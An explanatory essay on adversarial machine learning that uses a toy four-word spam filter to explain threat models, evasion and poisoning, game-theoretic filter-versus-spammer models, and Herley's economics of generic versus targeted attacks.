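# One learner against one attacker: the standard model of adversarial machine learning and its limits when attacks are sent to everyone

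## What a learner, an attacker and a threat model are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to make those systems withstand attack. Spam filtering is one of its oldest cases. A company trains a program on past email to tell junk from ordinary mail. When the senders of junk notice that less of it arrives, they rewrite it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early work on such attacks to 1988 and early work on attacks against spam filters to 2004.

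Papers in the field usually describe two parties. The learner is an organisation or system that trains a model to judge inputs, such as a spam filter or a malware detector. The attacker changes inputs so that the model misjudges them. An earlier paper of the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, defines the field as the study of learning techniques that work against "an adversarial opponent", in the singular. Much real spam and malware doesn't fit this description well, because somebody makes it once and sends it to many organisations, each with its own filter. A filter small enough to work by hand helps show what goes wrong with the two-party model in that case.

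### A spam filter with four words

A linear scorer gives every word a number, called its weight. It adds up the weights of the words that appear in a message, counting each word once, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Here is an invented one that knows four words:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 8% | 1% | +3 |
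| click | 20% | 5% | +2 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | −2 |
| regards | 10% | 20% | −1 |

The weights come from counting. "Prize" is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3. "Meeting" is four times as common in legitimate mail, which gives −2. A naive Bayes filter works this way. It is called naive because it makes the simplifying assumption that, within spam or within legitimate mail, words occur independently of one another. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek attacked a filter of this type and also a maximum entropy filter, which chooses its weights by a different criterion but also ends up with a list of weights and a threshold. Their filters used the same arithmetic with just under 290,000 features, and learned from half a million labelled Hotmail messages.

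With a threshold of 2.5, the filter blocks the message "Click to claim your prize", which scores 3 + 2 = 5. The spammer then adds the line "Good to see you at the meeting. Regards." The score falls to 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, and the message goes through with the offer intact. "Meeting" alone would have left the score at 3, still too high. The spammer could instead replace "prize" with "pr1ze" in the original message. The filter has no weight for that string, so the score is again 2.

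The learner could respond by lowering the threshold to 1.5, which catches both of these versions, but a lower threshold also blocks more legitimate mail. For example, a colleague's note that says "click here for the minutes" and contains none of the other three words scores 2, so the filter would now block it too.

### Evasion and poisoning

The spammer above carried out an evasion attack, which changes an input after the model has been trained so that the model gives the wrong answer. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data. Suppose the spammer floods the learner's users with junk that contains the word "meeting", the users report it, and at the next training round "meeting" appears in 16% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail. The word's weight rises from −2 to +1. A genuine invitation to "click to join the meeting", which used to score 0, now scores 3, and the filter blocks it.

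The two can overlap in practice, since padded spam that users report becomes training data. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to their filters. Their explanation is that so much spam already contained random words that the filters had learned to treat such words as signs of spam. Still, a template sent to thousands of organisations reaches models that already exist and succeeds or fails on the day it arrives, so one attack against many learners is mainly a problem of evasion.

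### What a threat model has to state

A threat model states who attacks, what they want, what they know, what they can change and what resources the attack takes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper that demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, describes it as "the conditions under which a defense argues security". Without those conditions, the claim that a filter is robust has no definite meaning. The four-word scorer with its threshold at 1.5 is safe against a spammer who may only add words, because adding both good words lowers the score only to 2. A spammer who may also misspell words can get past it, since "pr1ze" plus "regards" scores 1.

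The attacker's knowledge is the part of a threat model that researchers argue about most. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, which for the scorer means having the table of weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Anything in between is called gray-box.

A black-box attacker can still learn a good deal by sending test messages to a filter and seeing the verdicts. In Lowd and Meek's procedure, the attacker starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, then changes the accepted message into the blocked one a word at a time until the verdict flips. The result is a message that is barely blocked. The attacker then adds dictionary words to it, one per test. Any word that gets the message accepted is a good word, which the spammer can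 reuse. Against the four-word scorer, a message containing only "prize" scores 3 and could serve as the barely blocked message. Adding either "regards" or "meeting" gets it accepted, so two tests expose both words.

They also measured how much this access helps an attacker. With no feedback, an attacker working from public word lists could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words.

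Published papers define "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions in which one "white-box" attacker has the training data and another does not, while a "black-box" attacker owns models already trained for the same task. *Obfuscated Gradients* replaces the labels with a list of what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness at test time, and whether outsiders may query the model.

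Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and access a threat model should grant the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sets a minimum of the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Vassilev and colleagues defend the white-box assumption as a test against the worst case. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, concludes that research often assumes attackers have information they seldom have in real settings. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on systems that detect network intrusions. An outsider cannot see such a model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each input changes, which for a linear scorer are the weights), and the system isn't designed for outsiders to query.

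Both sides have a point, because they want the threat model for different purposes. A filter that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, provided both can make the same changes. But a filter that fails the white-box test may run for years without being attacked by anyone able to exploit the failure, and the test doesn't measure how often that happens.

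### What a change costs

The modification cost is what the attacker pays or loses by changing an input from its original form. A spammer could always evade a filter by sending a polite note about a meeting, but he doesn't because the note would sell nothing. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assigns each feature a cost per unit of change from the message the attacker would have liked to send, and the total is the sum of these costs over all the changes.

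In the four-word scorer example, suppose each added word has a cost of 1 because it dilutes the pitch, and spelling "prize" as "pr1ze" has a cost of 3 because it puts some readers off. At a threshold of 2.5, the spammer does better to add two words, at a total cost of 2, than to use the misspelling. The total cost can be multiplied by a weight λ, which sets how much the attacker minds changing the message. If a delivered message is worth 10, adding the two words is worthwhile as long as 2λ is less than 10. Once λ exceeds 5, the spammer does better to send the original and let the filter block it.

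The real cost of an attack is harder to measure than a price per word. Papers tend to count queries, meaning test inputs sent to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Which attack was cheaper depends on the value of the attackers' time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

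### Best response, Stackelberg game, Nash equilibrium

Both sides adapt, so game theory is the natural tool. In this example, the learner chooses between the two thresholds, and the spammer chooses between the plain template and the one padded with "meeting" and "regards". If a message is delivered, the spammer gains 10 and the learner loses 6. The strict threshold reduces the learner's payoff by 2 because of lost mail, whatever the spammer does. With λ at 1, padding reduces the spammer's payoff by 2.

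| | Plain template | Padded template |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 2.5** | learner 0, spammer 0 | learner −6, spammer +8 |
| **Threshold 1.5** | learner −2, spammer 0 | learner −2, spammer −2 |

(The table leaves out "pr1ze" plus a good word, which would beat both thresholds at a higher price. Two templates are enough to show the idea.)

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff for that player, given the other's choice. Against the threshold of 2.5, the spammer's best response is to pad, which gets it 8 instead of 0. Against 1.5, it is to send the plain template and save the effort of padding. The learner's best response is the strict threshold of 1.5 if the spammer pads, and the lenient one of 2.5 if the spammer sends the plain template.

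A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. No single cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium. If the spammer pads, the learner tightens the threshold. Padding is then wasted effort, so the spammer stops, the learner relaxes the threshold, and the spammer starts padding again. There is an equilibrium if both sides choose at random, with the learner using the strict threshold four days in five and the spammer padding one message in three. The learner then loses 2 on average, and one message in fifteen gets through.

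In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice. If the learner goes first, it loses 6 with a threshold of 2.5, because the spammer pads, but only 2 with a threshold of 1.5, because the spammer doesn't. So the learner picks 1.5 and no spam arrives. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since the learner would gain 2 by relaxing the threshold if the spammer kept sending the plain template. The learner keeps the strict threshold because the spammer would see the change and start padding. A learner who can commit to probabilities for each threshold does a little better. If it uses the strict threshold slightly more than four days in five, the spammer gains nothing by padding, and the learner's average loss drops to about 1.6.

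The order of moves stops mattering if changes are expensive. If λ rises to 6, padding loses money against either threshold, so the spammer always sends the plain template and the learner chooses the threshold of 2.5. This pair of choices is then both the Nash equilibrium and the Stackelberg outcome.

The threat model specifies what the attacker can see, and this determines which game describes a given filter. A spammer with an account at the mail provider can test messages against the deployed filter and respond to it, as a Stackelberg follower does. Other systems may not give the attacker usable feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, whose output combines several layers and does not arrive immediately, so an attacker may not be able to tell which message caused a verdict.

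### One template, thousands of filters

So far we have assumed a single filter. That suits a targeted attack, which is chosen or made for a particular victim, with effort spent on that victim. (Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted" differently, for an evasion attack in which the attacker picks the wrong answer the model will give.) A generic attack is one message or program made once and used against many victims. It is attractive because the work of making it is spread over all of them. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, observe that a spammer wants the largest audience for the least effort, and that a variety of filters makes one attack less likely to work on them all.

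Their own small test supports this. They padded a short spam message with common English words and ran a thousand versions of each length past two filters. With 100 words added, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of the thousand as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. The other filter, CRM114, let none through at any length up to 400 words. The test used only one message and two filters, which they had trained in different ways, and they called for larger tests. Lowd and Meek saw a milder version of the same effect. When they picked good words with the help of Reuters news articles, they needed about 112 to beat their naive Bayes filter and about 735 to beat their maximum entropy filter. With a list based on Usenet messages, they needed 257 and 149 respectively. An attack prepared on one model is said to transfer when it succeeds against a different model, and transfer evidently comes in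 degrees.

Suppose the four-word filter belongs to a law firm, and a hospital trains its own filter on its own mail. In the hospital's filter, "meeting" has a weight of zero and "patient" has −2. The template padded for the law firm scores 4 at the hospital, and the hospital's filter blocks it. The spammer could add "patient" as well and get past both filters with three added words instead of two. A third organisation might require a fourth word, and eventually the message is no longer worth sending, or the spammer gives up on reaching the hospital. The hospital's choice of weights has then changed what arrives at the law firm, though nobody at the hospital was thinking about the law firm. Economists call such a side effect an externality, and a table with only one learner cannot represent it.

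Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018) raised this difficulty in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* and modelled it as a game in which an attacker sends one attack to several learners. They note that most earlier work pits one learner against one attacker, whereas those who send generic spam and malware face "not a single learner, but many such learners, all making autonomous decisions". The definition of a best response takes the other side's choice as given. Here the other side is thousands of organisations that have each made their own choice, and the spammer has one template to send them all, so it is unclear whose filter he is responding to.

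## The two-player spam games of 2004 and 2011

Later two-player work builds mainly on two papers about spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave a filter and a spammer explicit payoffs and computed one move for each. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), Brückner and Scheffer had the learner commit to a filter first and the sender respond to it.

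### The cheapest disguise and the filter's reply

In 2004 people usually dealt with a new spam trick by rebuilding the filter by hand, and Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of that work. Their learner uses naive Bayes, like the four-word filter, but also weighs how bad each kind of mistake is. A correct decision scores 1, delivering a spam message scores −1, and blocking a legitimate message scores −10, −100 or −1,000, depending on the experiment. At −10, the filter blocks only messages that are more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. At −1,000, the ratio has to exceed 500.

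Each delivered message adds 20 to the spammer's payoff, and each change he makes subtracts from it. He looks for the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest total reduction. If that total is less than 20, he makes them. Otherwise he sends the original. For "Click to claim your prize" and the four-word filter with a threshold of 2.5, the changes that reduce his payoff least are the familiar padding with "meeting" and "regards".

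With thousands of words and a different price for each change, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues round each word's effect on the score to a whole number of small units, then build a table of the cheapest way to lower the score by one unit, two units and so on, first using only one word, then two, then three. To fill in each new entry, they only have to compare changing the next word with leaving it alone. The answer is approximate, but finer rounding can make it as precise as needed.

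The learner responds by working backwards from each incoming message to all the original spam messages that this spammer would have turned into it. It adds up the probabilities of those originals and uses the total where the old filter used the incoming message's own probability in past spam.

If the words are independent, messages containing all four make up 0.0032% of spam and 0.0008% of legitimate mail. The ratio is 4, which gives the score of 2. But the spammer adds whichever of the two good words is missing to every message containing "click" and "prize", so all of those messages, 1.6% of spam, now contain all four words. The ratio becomes 2,000, the score rises to about 11, and the filter blocks the message.

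The spammer in the model never sends "Click to claim your prize" without padding, so the corrected probability of finding the plain message in spam is zero, and the new filter delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this helps some legitimate messages that the old filter wrongly blocked. They now get through because a spammer would have changed them. But the correction can also let generic attacks through, since a spammer who wrote his template with another organisation's filter in mind, or none, may send exactly the message that this filter no longer blocks.

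### What the 2004 experiments found

They tested the two filters on two small collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spam messages. In one scenario the spammer could add about 20 words, each counting equally toward his limit. In another the limit was on characters, and he could add about 200. In the last he could only replace words with synonyms, and each replacement counted the same as an added word in the first scenario. The table gives the number of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages that got through.

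| Spammer's options | Ordinary filter (blocked legitimate message costs 10) | New filter (10) | Ordinary filter (1,000) | New filter (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not reported | 165 | not reported |
| Add words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Add characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Use synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

The added words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the new filter almost completely undid the damage. The new filter wrongly blocked one legitimate message in one of its nine runs and none in the others, while the ordinary filter blocked one or two in every run. On Email-Data, where spam is more than half the mail, the disguised spam pushed the ordinary filter's average utility below zero.

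These numbers are impressive, but the spammer in the experiment is a program that behaves exactly as the new filter assumes. It is given the filter's probabilities and both sides' payoffs, but no information that the filter is about to change. A year later, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it unlikely to hold exactly, but hoped that each side could roughly estimate the other's parameters.

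The disguise was also tailored to an unusual recipient, a linguistics mailing list. The best good words there are presumably words that linguists use, and it's hard to say how far they would help spam get past a bank's filter. Filters trained on Ling-Spam and tested on Email-Data did only marginally worse than filters trained on Email-Data itself, which suggests that some vocabulary carries over. Both collections look academic, though, so this result says little about how much filters can differ between organisations.

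They also let the game run for more rounds. In each round the spammer trains his own naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and prepares his next disguise against that model. When the disguise consisted of added words, the game never settled, and the learner's utility alternated between two values. The good words of one round appear in so much spam that the next model counts them as signs of spam. The spammer then drops them, they become good words again, and he reuses them a round later. The two-threshold game has the same kind of cycle.

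### The nested problems of 2011

Brückner and Scheffer objected that most earlier games treated the attacker's gain as the learner's loss. A fraudster with stolen account details wants to make money from them, which isn't simply the reverse of what a mail provider wants. Brückner and Scheffer's own 2009 model had dropped this assumption, but they also objected to its having both sides choose at the same time. Its Nash equilibrium is a safe choice for the learner only if there is exactly one equilibrium, the attacker also plays it, and the attacker has no information about the filter. A spammer who can send test messages violates the last condition.

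So in the 2011 game the learner moves first. Let x be a message written as a list of numbers, w the filter's weights, and w·x the score. The sender replaces each message x with the x′ that minimises

(sender's loss at score w·x′) + (λ/2) × (squared distance between x and x′).

The learner chooses the w that minimises

(average learner's loss on the replaced messages) + (ρ/2) × (sum of the squared weights).

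The second term in the learner's problem discourages extreme weights that happen to suit a small training sample. The problem is hard to solve because the replaced messages depend on w, so evaluating each candidate filter requires solving the sender's problem first. If several replies are equally good for the sender, the learner assumes the sender will choose the one that hurts the learner most.

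Nested problems like this are hard in general, even if everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make this one manageable by letting x′ be any point in the space of features, whether or not anyone could write such a message. With a suitably smooth loss, the sender then has a single best reply, which is to move the message directly against the weights. If his loss is just the score, the reply is x′ = x − w/λ, and every score falls by the sum of the squared weights divided by λ. Brückner and Scheffer substitute this reply into the learner's problem, which leaves one minimisation instead of two.

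For the four-word filter, the squared weights add up to 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 18. Suppose λ is 6 (λ multiplies a squared distance here, so its value isn't comparable with those in the earlier examples). The score of "Click to claim your prize" falls by 3, from 5 to 2, and the message gets through. The new message contains half a "prize", two-thirds of a "click", a third of a "meeting" and a sixth of a "regards". Nobody can send such a message, but it represents the general direction in which the spammer will edit.

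They tried three kinds of sender. With a linear loss, every sender wants a lower score, however low it already is. The resulting filter is equivalent to a known variant of the support vector machine (a method that looks for the widest gap between two classes) that requires a wider margin on the spam side. With a logistic loss, a sender gains less from lowering the score further as it falls, so senders of legitimate mail have little reason to change anything. At λ = 4, the model's sender made about 15 additions and 18 deletions per spam message, against fewer than two of each per legitimate message. At λ = 1,024, the sender made less than one of each per spam message and none in legitimate mail. The third kind of sender wants to do the learner as much harm as possible.

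Brückner and Scheffer merge everyone who writes to the recipient, legitimate or not, into a "single, amalgamated player". Their formulas allow some messages to matter more to this player than others, but in the experiments they weighted all messages equally.

### What the 2011 experiments found

They used four collections of mail, all much larger than those of 2004:

- 169,612 messages from an email service provider, from 2007 to 2010
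- 128,117 from public mailing lists, with spam from a trap, from 1999 to 2006
- 108,178 from newsletters and the authors' own mail, from 2005 to 2010
- 75,496 from a public benchmark, TREC 2007, from a few months of that year

For each collection, they trained every method 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000, then tested it on all later messages, divided by date into 20 slices. Their measure combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter catches. Four collections with 20 slices each give 80 comparisons between any two methods. The table shows how often the method in the row did significantly better and significantly worse than the method in the column.

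| | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | 2009 Nash model | Stackelberg, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stackelberg, logistic** | 69–6 | 57–5 | 16–14 | – |
| **Stackelberg, linear** | 54–6 | 48–6 | 17–33 | 10–23 |
| **Stackelberg, worst case** | 50–8 | 29–0 | 2–57 | 9–48 |
| **Support vector machine for invariances** | 64–2 | 41–3 | 6–40 | 18–30 |
| **2009 Nash model** | 72–0 | 72–0 | – | 14–16 |

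(The support vector machine for invariances is an older method that also prepares for the worst change within limits.)

Every filter that modeled an attacker did better than the two ordinary methods. The order of moves, which was the point of the new game, made much less difference. The logistic Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The Nash filter also had the better record against the ordinary methods.

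The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and the game took more computation to solve. On the TREC messages, most methods did about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attributed this to the short period the messages covered, in which the mail had hardly changed.

It's less clear what these results show about the game itself. The spam in the four collections was real, but its senders wrote it before these filters existed and were presumably adapting to the filters that many providers were using at the time. The experiment shows that spam drifted in roughly the direction the model predicts, and that a filter that allows for the drift stays effective longer. But the 2004 experiments used a simulated spammer and the 2011 experiments used spam written for other people's filters, so neither shows one real spammer responding to one learner.

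### More kinds of attacker, still one learner

Later authors mostly extended the attacker's side. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio point out that each player in the 2004 game adapts only once. In their game, a defender faces someone who is an attacker with some probability and otherwise an ordinary user, and they compute all the Nash equilibria. They find that the defender has to randomise, as the learner with two thresholds did. It should mix a few simple rules, each of which flags any behaviour that would earn an attacker more than a certain amount. The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only in the kinds of behaviour that earn him the most.

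A learner may also not know what the attacker wants. In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) represent this uncertainty with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible attacker objective. They apply it to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, and work out conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium.

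Suppose the learner in the two-threshold game moves first and doesn't know whether the spammer's λ is 1 or 6. If the learner chooses the lenient threshold, a spammer with λ = 1 pads his message and the learner loses 6. A spammer with λ = 6 never pads, so the learner loses nothing. With the strict threshold, the learner loses 2 in either case. The lenient threshold is better if the learner's prior probability that λ = 1 is below 1/3.

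*A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) returned to this kind of game after computational difficulties had limited its use. The game still has two players. Tong and colleagues write that the earlier work on regression, including that of Großhans and colleagues, stays "within a single-learner and single-attacker framework".

At first sight, Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) come closest to having several learners in *Playing to Learn Better*. Their learner has three neural networks that sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative. They trained one on clean text only and hardened the other two with examples in which an attack had replaced one or two characters. The stronger networks cost more to use. The attacker sends clean text or text with one, two or three replacements. The learner doesn't know which kind is coming, so it plays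 repeatedly against a simulated attacker to estimate how common each is, then decides how often to use each network.

The most hardened network alone was right on 94% of clean reviews and 75% of those with three replacements. One of two rules for choosing among the three networks was right on 93% and 72%, at a lower total cost by the paper's accounting. That rule matched networks to attacks only loosely, and it sent reviews with one replacement most often to the network with no hardening.

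Still, one organisation owns all three networks and chooses among them to maximise a single payoff. In the earlier example, neither the law firm nor the hospital chooses the other's filter or bears the other's losses. The attacker in the 2020 game comes in several types, but each type faces the same learner.

Researchers were still using the two-player game in October 2024. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) removes the 2011 game's assumption that the attacker has a single best reply. The attacker in this version controls how often each word appears in newly generated messages, rather than editing existing ones. If several choices are equally good for the attacker, the learner prepares for the one that harms the learner most.

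The models were trained on the earliest 2,000 items and tested on later years, using 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. On the emails, at least one version of the new model beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003 on. On the reviews, the 2011 model did better from 2004 to 2006, and every version of the new model did better from 2012 to 2014.

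The phrase "at least one version" matters because the researchers tried seven settings for how much artificial spam or how many fake reviews the attacker could add. The smallest settings did best, but someone choosing a setting in advance wouldn't know that. The results also depended heavily on where the calculation started. For emails up to 2001, the new model was generally worse than a filter that ignored attackers.

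### Why the form lasted

One reason is that even a two-player game is hard to solve. A filter assigns a verdict to every possible message. Four words allow 16 messages and therefore 65,536 filters, and each additional word squares the number of filters. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that computing a Nash equilibrium would generally be infeasible, so they modeled only one move by each side. Brückner and Scheffer got further because the sender's best reply in their game depends only on the learner's weights, so they could substitute it into the learner's problem. If the same template also has to get past the hospital's filter, the best reply depends on the hospital's weights too, and the law firm can no longer solve its problem separately.

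The available data also suit the two-player form. A spam benchmark is a set of messages with labels and usually dates. Anyone can train a filter on the earlier messages and test it on the later ones, as both the 2011 and the 2024 papers did with TREC mail. Such a benchmark doesn't normally record which other organisations received the same template, or what their filters did with it. To study many learners, a researcher would have to collect different data or simulate the other learners.

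The two-player form also suits a client's needs. A mail provider wants fewer complaints from its own users and can change only its own filter. The learner's payoff in these games is that provider's payoff. The 2011 work used one provider's mail and received financial support from STRATO AG, a web-hosting company. I see nothing wrong with that, but a provider that gets a better filter from such work has little reason to ask how its choice affects the spam others receive.

 

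### The worst-case defence

There is a good argument that none of this matters for security. Fix the set of changes that an attacker can make to a message. A generic attack is one choice from that set, and the attack that does the law firm the most harm is the worst choice in the same set. The generic attack therefore can't harm the firm more than the worst tailored one. In symbols, if A(x) is the set of messages that the attacker can make from x, and H is the harm to the firm, then for every generic attack g in A(x)

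H(g) ≤ the maximum of H(x′) over all x′ in A(x).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the hospital or on anyone else's filter. If the firm trains its filter to keep that maximum low, it has a guarantee against every template, whichever learner the spammer was targeting, and it doesn't need to know how many other learners there are. The worst-case version of the 2011 game can provide such a filter. If each message can move only a fixed distance, the two nested problems reduce to minimising the learner's loss under the worst allowed change.

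The argument is valid, but it applies only to a learner that prepares for the worst change, not to one that prepares for the reply it expects from a profit-seeking spammer. The 2004 filter is of the second kind, and it delivers the plain message that the spammer in its model would never send. The argument doesn't cover the linear and logistic games of 2011 either, because a sender who doesn't play his best reply may do more harm than one who does. So the best defence of the two-player model supports the worst-case version, which Brückner and Scheffer considered too pessimistic. In their tests, both worst-case filters beat the ordinary methods but lost more often than they won against the Nash and logistic Stackelberg filters.

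A guarantee can also have drawbacks. The four-word filter's stricter threshold, for example, blocks some legitimate mail. If most incoming spam is generic and poorly suited to evading the filter, the firm loses that mail for protection it seldom needs.

The argument's main assumption is that the generic attack and the tailored one are limited to the same set of changes. In the 2004 game, the spammer stops at about 20 words because each word costs 1 and one delivered message is worth 20, so the limit depends on what a single delivery to a single learner earns. A template sent to many organisations can earn more, and the limit may rise with the number of victims. Suppose the law firm's filter also has a weight of −1 for "minutes". If the spammer can add two words, the lowest score he can reach is 2, which is above the threshold of 1.5, so the filter still blocks the message. If he can add three,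 he reaches 1 and gets through, so the guarantee for two words, though correct, doesn't extend to three.

Researchers rarely have good evidence for where to set such a limit, since hardly any of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed estimated what an attack would cost. They also argue, partly from three case studies of real systems, that real attackers succeed with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against more elaborate attacks. If real attackers know as little as the survey of 271 practitioners suggests, they will struggle to tailor an attack to any particular filter, whatever their budget.

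## Why online criminals attack everyone at once

Even an attacker who could tailor an attack to one filter may not find it worth the effort. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley uses this point to object to how security researchers usually describe threats. In the usual description, Alice has something to protect, and Mallory tries one attack after another until one works or none are left, so Alice is safe only if she blocks them all. Herley accepts this for a single Alice, but the internet had about two billion users when he wrote. Even if there were two million attackers, which would make cybercriminals about a third as common as software developers, there would be 1,000 users for each attacker, so most users can't be facing a persistent attacker of their own.

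Blocking every attack is therefore enough to protect anyone, but only the few people who have a Mallory, an attacker targeting them individually, need to do it. If everyone needed to, partial precautions would be worthless and the many people who ignore most security advice would be robbed constantly, but most of them are not.

There are too few attackers to give two billion people individual attention, but one attacker with a program can still reach millions of them. Herley explains which attacks people actually face by looking at what attacks cost and what they earn.

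### Profit and scale

An attacker who wants money has to satisfy

E{G} > C,

where E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting the failures, and C is the average cost. If one attempt in 50 succeeds and a success brings in $100, the average gain is $2, so an attempt has to cost less than $2. The cost includes finding the victims and turning access into money.

If attacks were free, this condition would not rule any out, and Alice would again have to block everything. Herley argues that attacks are never free. Free spam would overwhelm all other traffic, and a thief with a stolen password still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so the thief needs a "money mule", who accepts the stolen transfer and sends the money on irreversibly, for example by Western Union. A mule can accept only one or two transfers before they start to bounce, so a thief with a million passwords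 and ten mules can empty perhaps 20 accounts.

Costs also differ in how they grow. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N).

Generic attacks, such as spam, mass phishing and self-spreading viruses, are scalable. Targeted attacks are non-scalable, meaning that their cost is proportional to the number of people attacked, because somebody has to do some work for each person, such as finding out where they went to school to answer a security question. Most types of attack are non-scalable, but most of the attacks that people see are scalable.

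Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out when it pays to attack everyone. Let d be the share of people who would be profitable victims, G the net gain from each of them, and C the loss on each of the others. Attacking everyone makes money if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, or

d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are profitable victims, attacking everyone is profitable only if the gain from each victim is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. If only one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, the gain has to be more than 9,999 times that cost. That is possible for an email that costs a tiny fraction of a cent. But if each attempt takes an hour of work at $7.25, each victim has to yield more than $72,000, so the attacker has to choose whom to attack.

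### What a targeted attacker has to make up

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares two attackers who spend the same amount, one on a scalable attack and the other on a targeted one. Each earns N × Y × V, where N is the number of people reached, Y is the yield (the share of them who become victims) and V is the average value of a victim. The targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so needs a higher yield or a higher average value to earn as much.

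Herley takes a campaign of 350 million spam emails that brought in $2,800 and assumes that it cost the same amount to run. For $2,800, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each person can reach only 386 people, or about one person for every 900,000 emails in the spam campaign.

A better yield is not nearly enough to close this gap. In one phishing experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic email and 72% for one that used personal information, a factor of 4.5. An attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people would still need victims worth about 22,000 times the average. If the original spam campaign had increased its yield by the same factor, the extra income would have paid for only two or three thousandths of a cent of personalisation per message. No human can work for that little, so the argument depends on how cheaply a machine can personalise messages.

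The same reasoning applies to the law firm's filter. Padding a template to get past it improves the yield at only one organisation, so unless the people at the firm are worth far more than other recipients, the spammer does better to spend the time reaching more organisations.

A targeted attacker needs a few victims who are worth far more than the rest, and must be able to identify them. Herley notes that wealth and fame are distributed roughly this way. He says under 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, which seems much too low, but if a few people are very rich, most people will be below the average. The targeted attacker ignores that majority, regardless of how strong their passwords are.

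### Finding one person in 10,000

Suppose a city has a million people, of whom 100 would be profitable victims, and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. If he attacks all 100 profitable victims, he can make up to 2,000 attempts without losing money. That leaves 1,900 attempts for the other 999,900 people, or about 0.19% of them. The signs he uses to pick targets, such as an address, an employer or a job title, therefore have to be about 526 times as common among the profitable victims as among everyone else. If he attacks only ten of the 100, he can make only 200 attempts, so he needs the same ratio.

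Herley's own figure is 500. It comes from a simpler formula that is nearly exact when profitable victims are rare and most attempts fail. Let T be the share of attempts that have to succeed, here 1/20, and let d be the share of profitable victims in the population, here 1/10,000. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of profitable victims that he attacks, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of everyone else that he attacks. He covers his costs if

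tp/fp ≥ T/d.

In other words, the attacker has to be T/d times as likely to attack a given profitable victim as a given unprofitable person. This gets harder as profitable victims get rarer. Suppose certain signs give a 90% chance that someone is profitable when one person in 100 is. When only one in 100,000 is, the same signs give a chance of about 0.9%.

For comparison, Herley cites a tp/fp ratio of about 14.5 for mammograms and about 7.8 for appendectomies. Doctors have had decades of practice and very large numbers of known cases to learn from.

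An attacker can improve the ratio by being more selective, but then he misses more victims. Suppose he gives everyone a score and attacks those above some cutoff. Plotting tp against fp for every cutoff gives a receiver operating characteristic curve. The attacker can make money only at points on the curve above the line from the origin with slope T/d.

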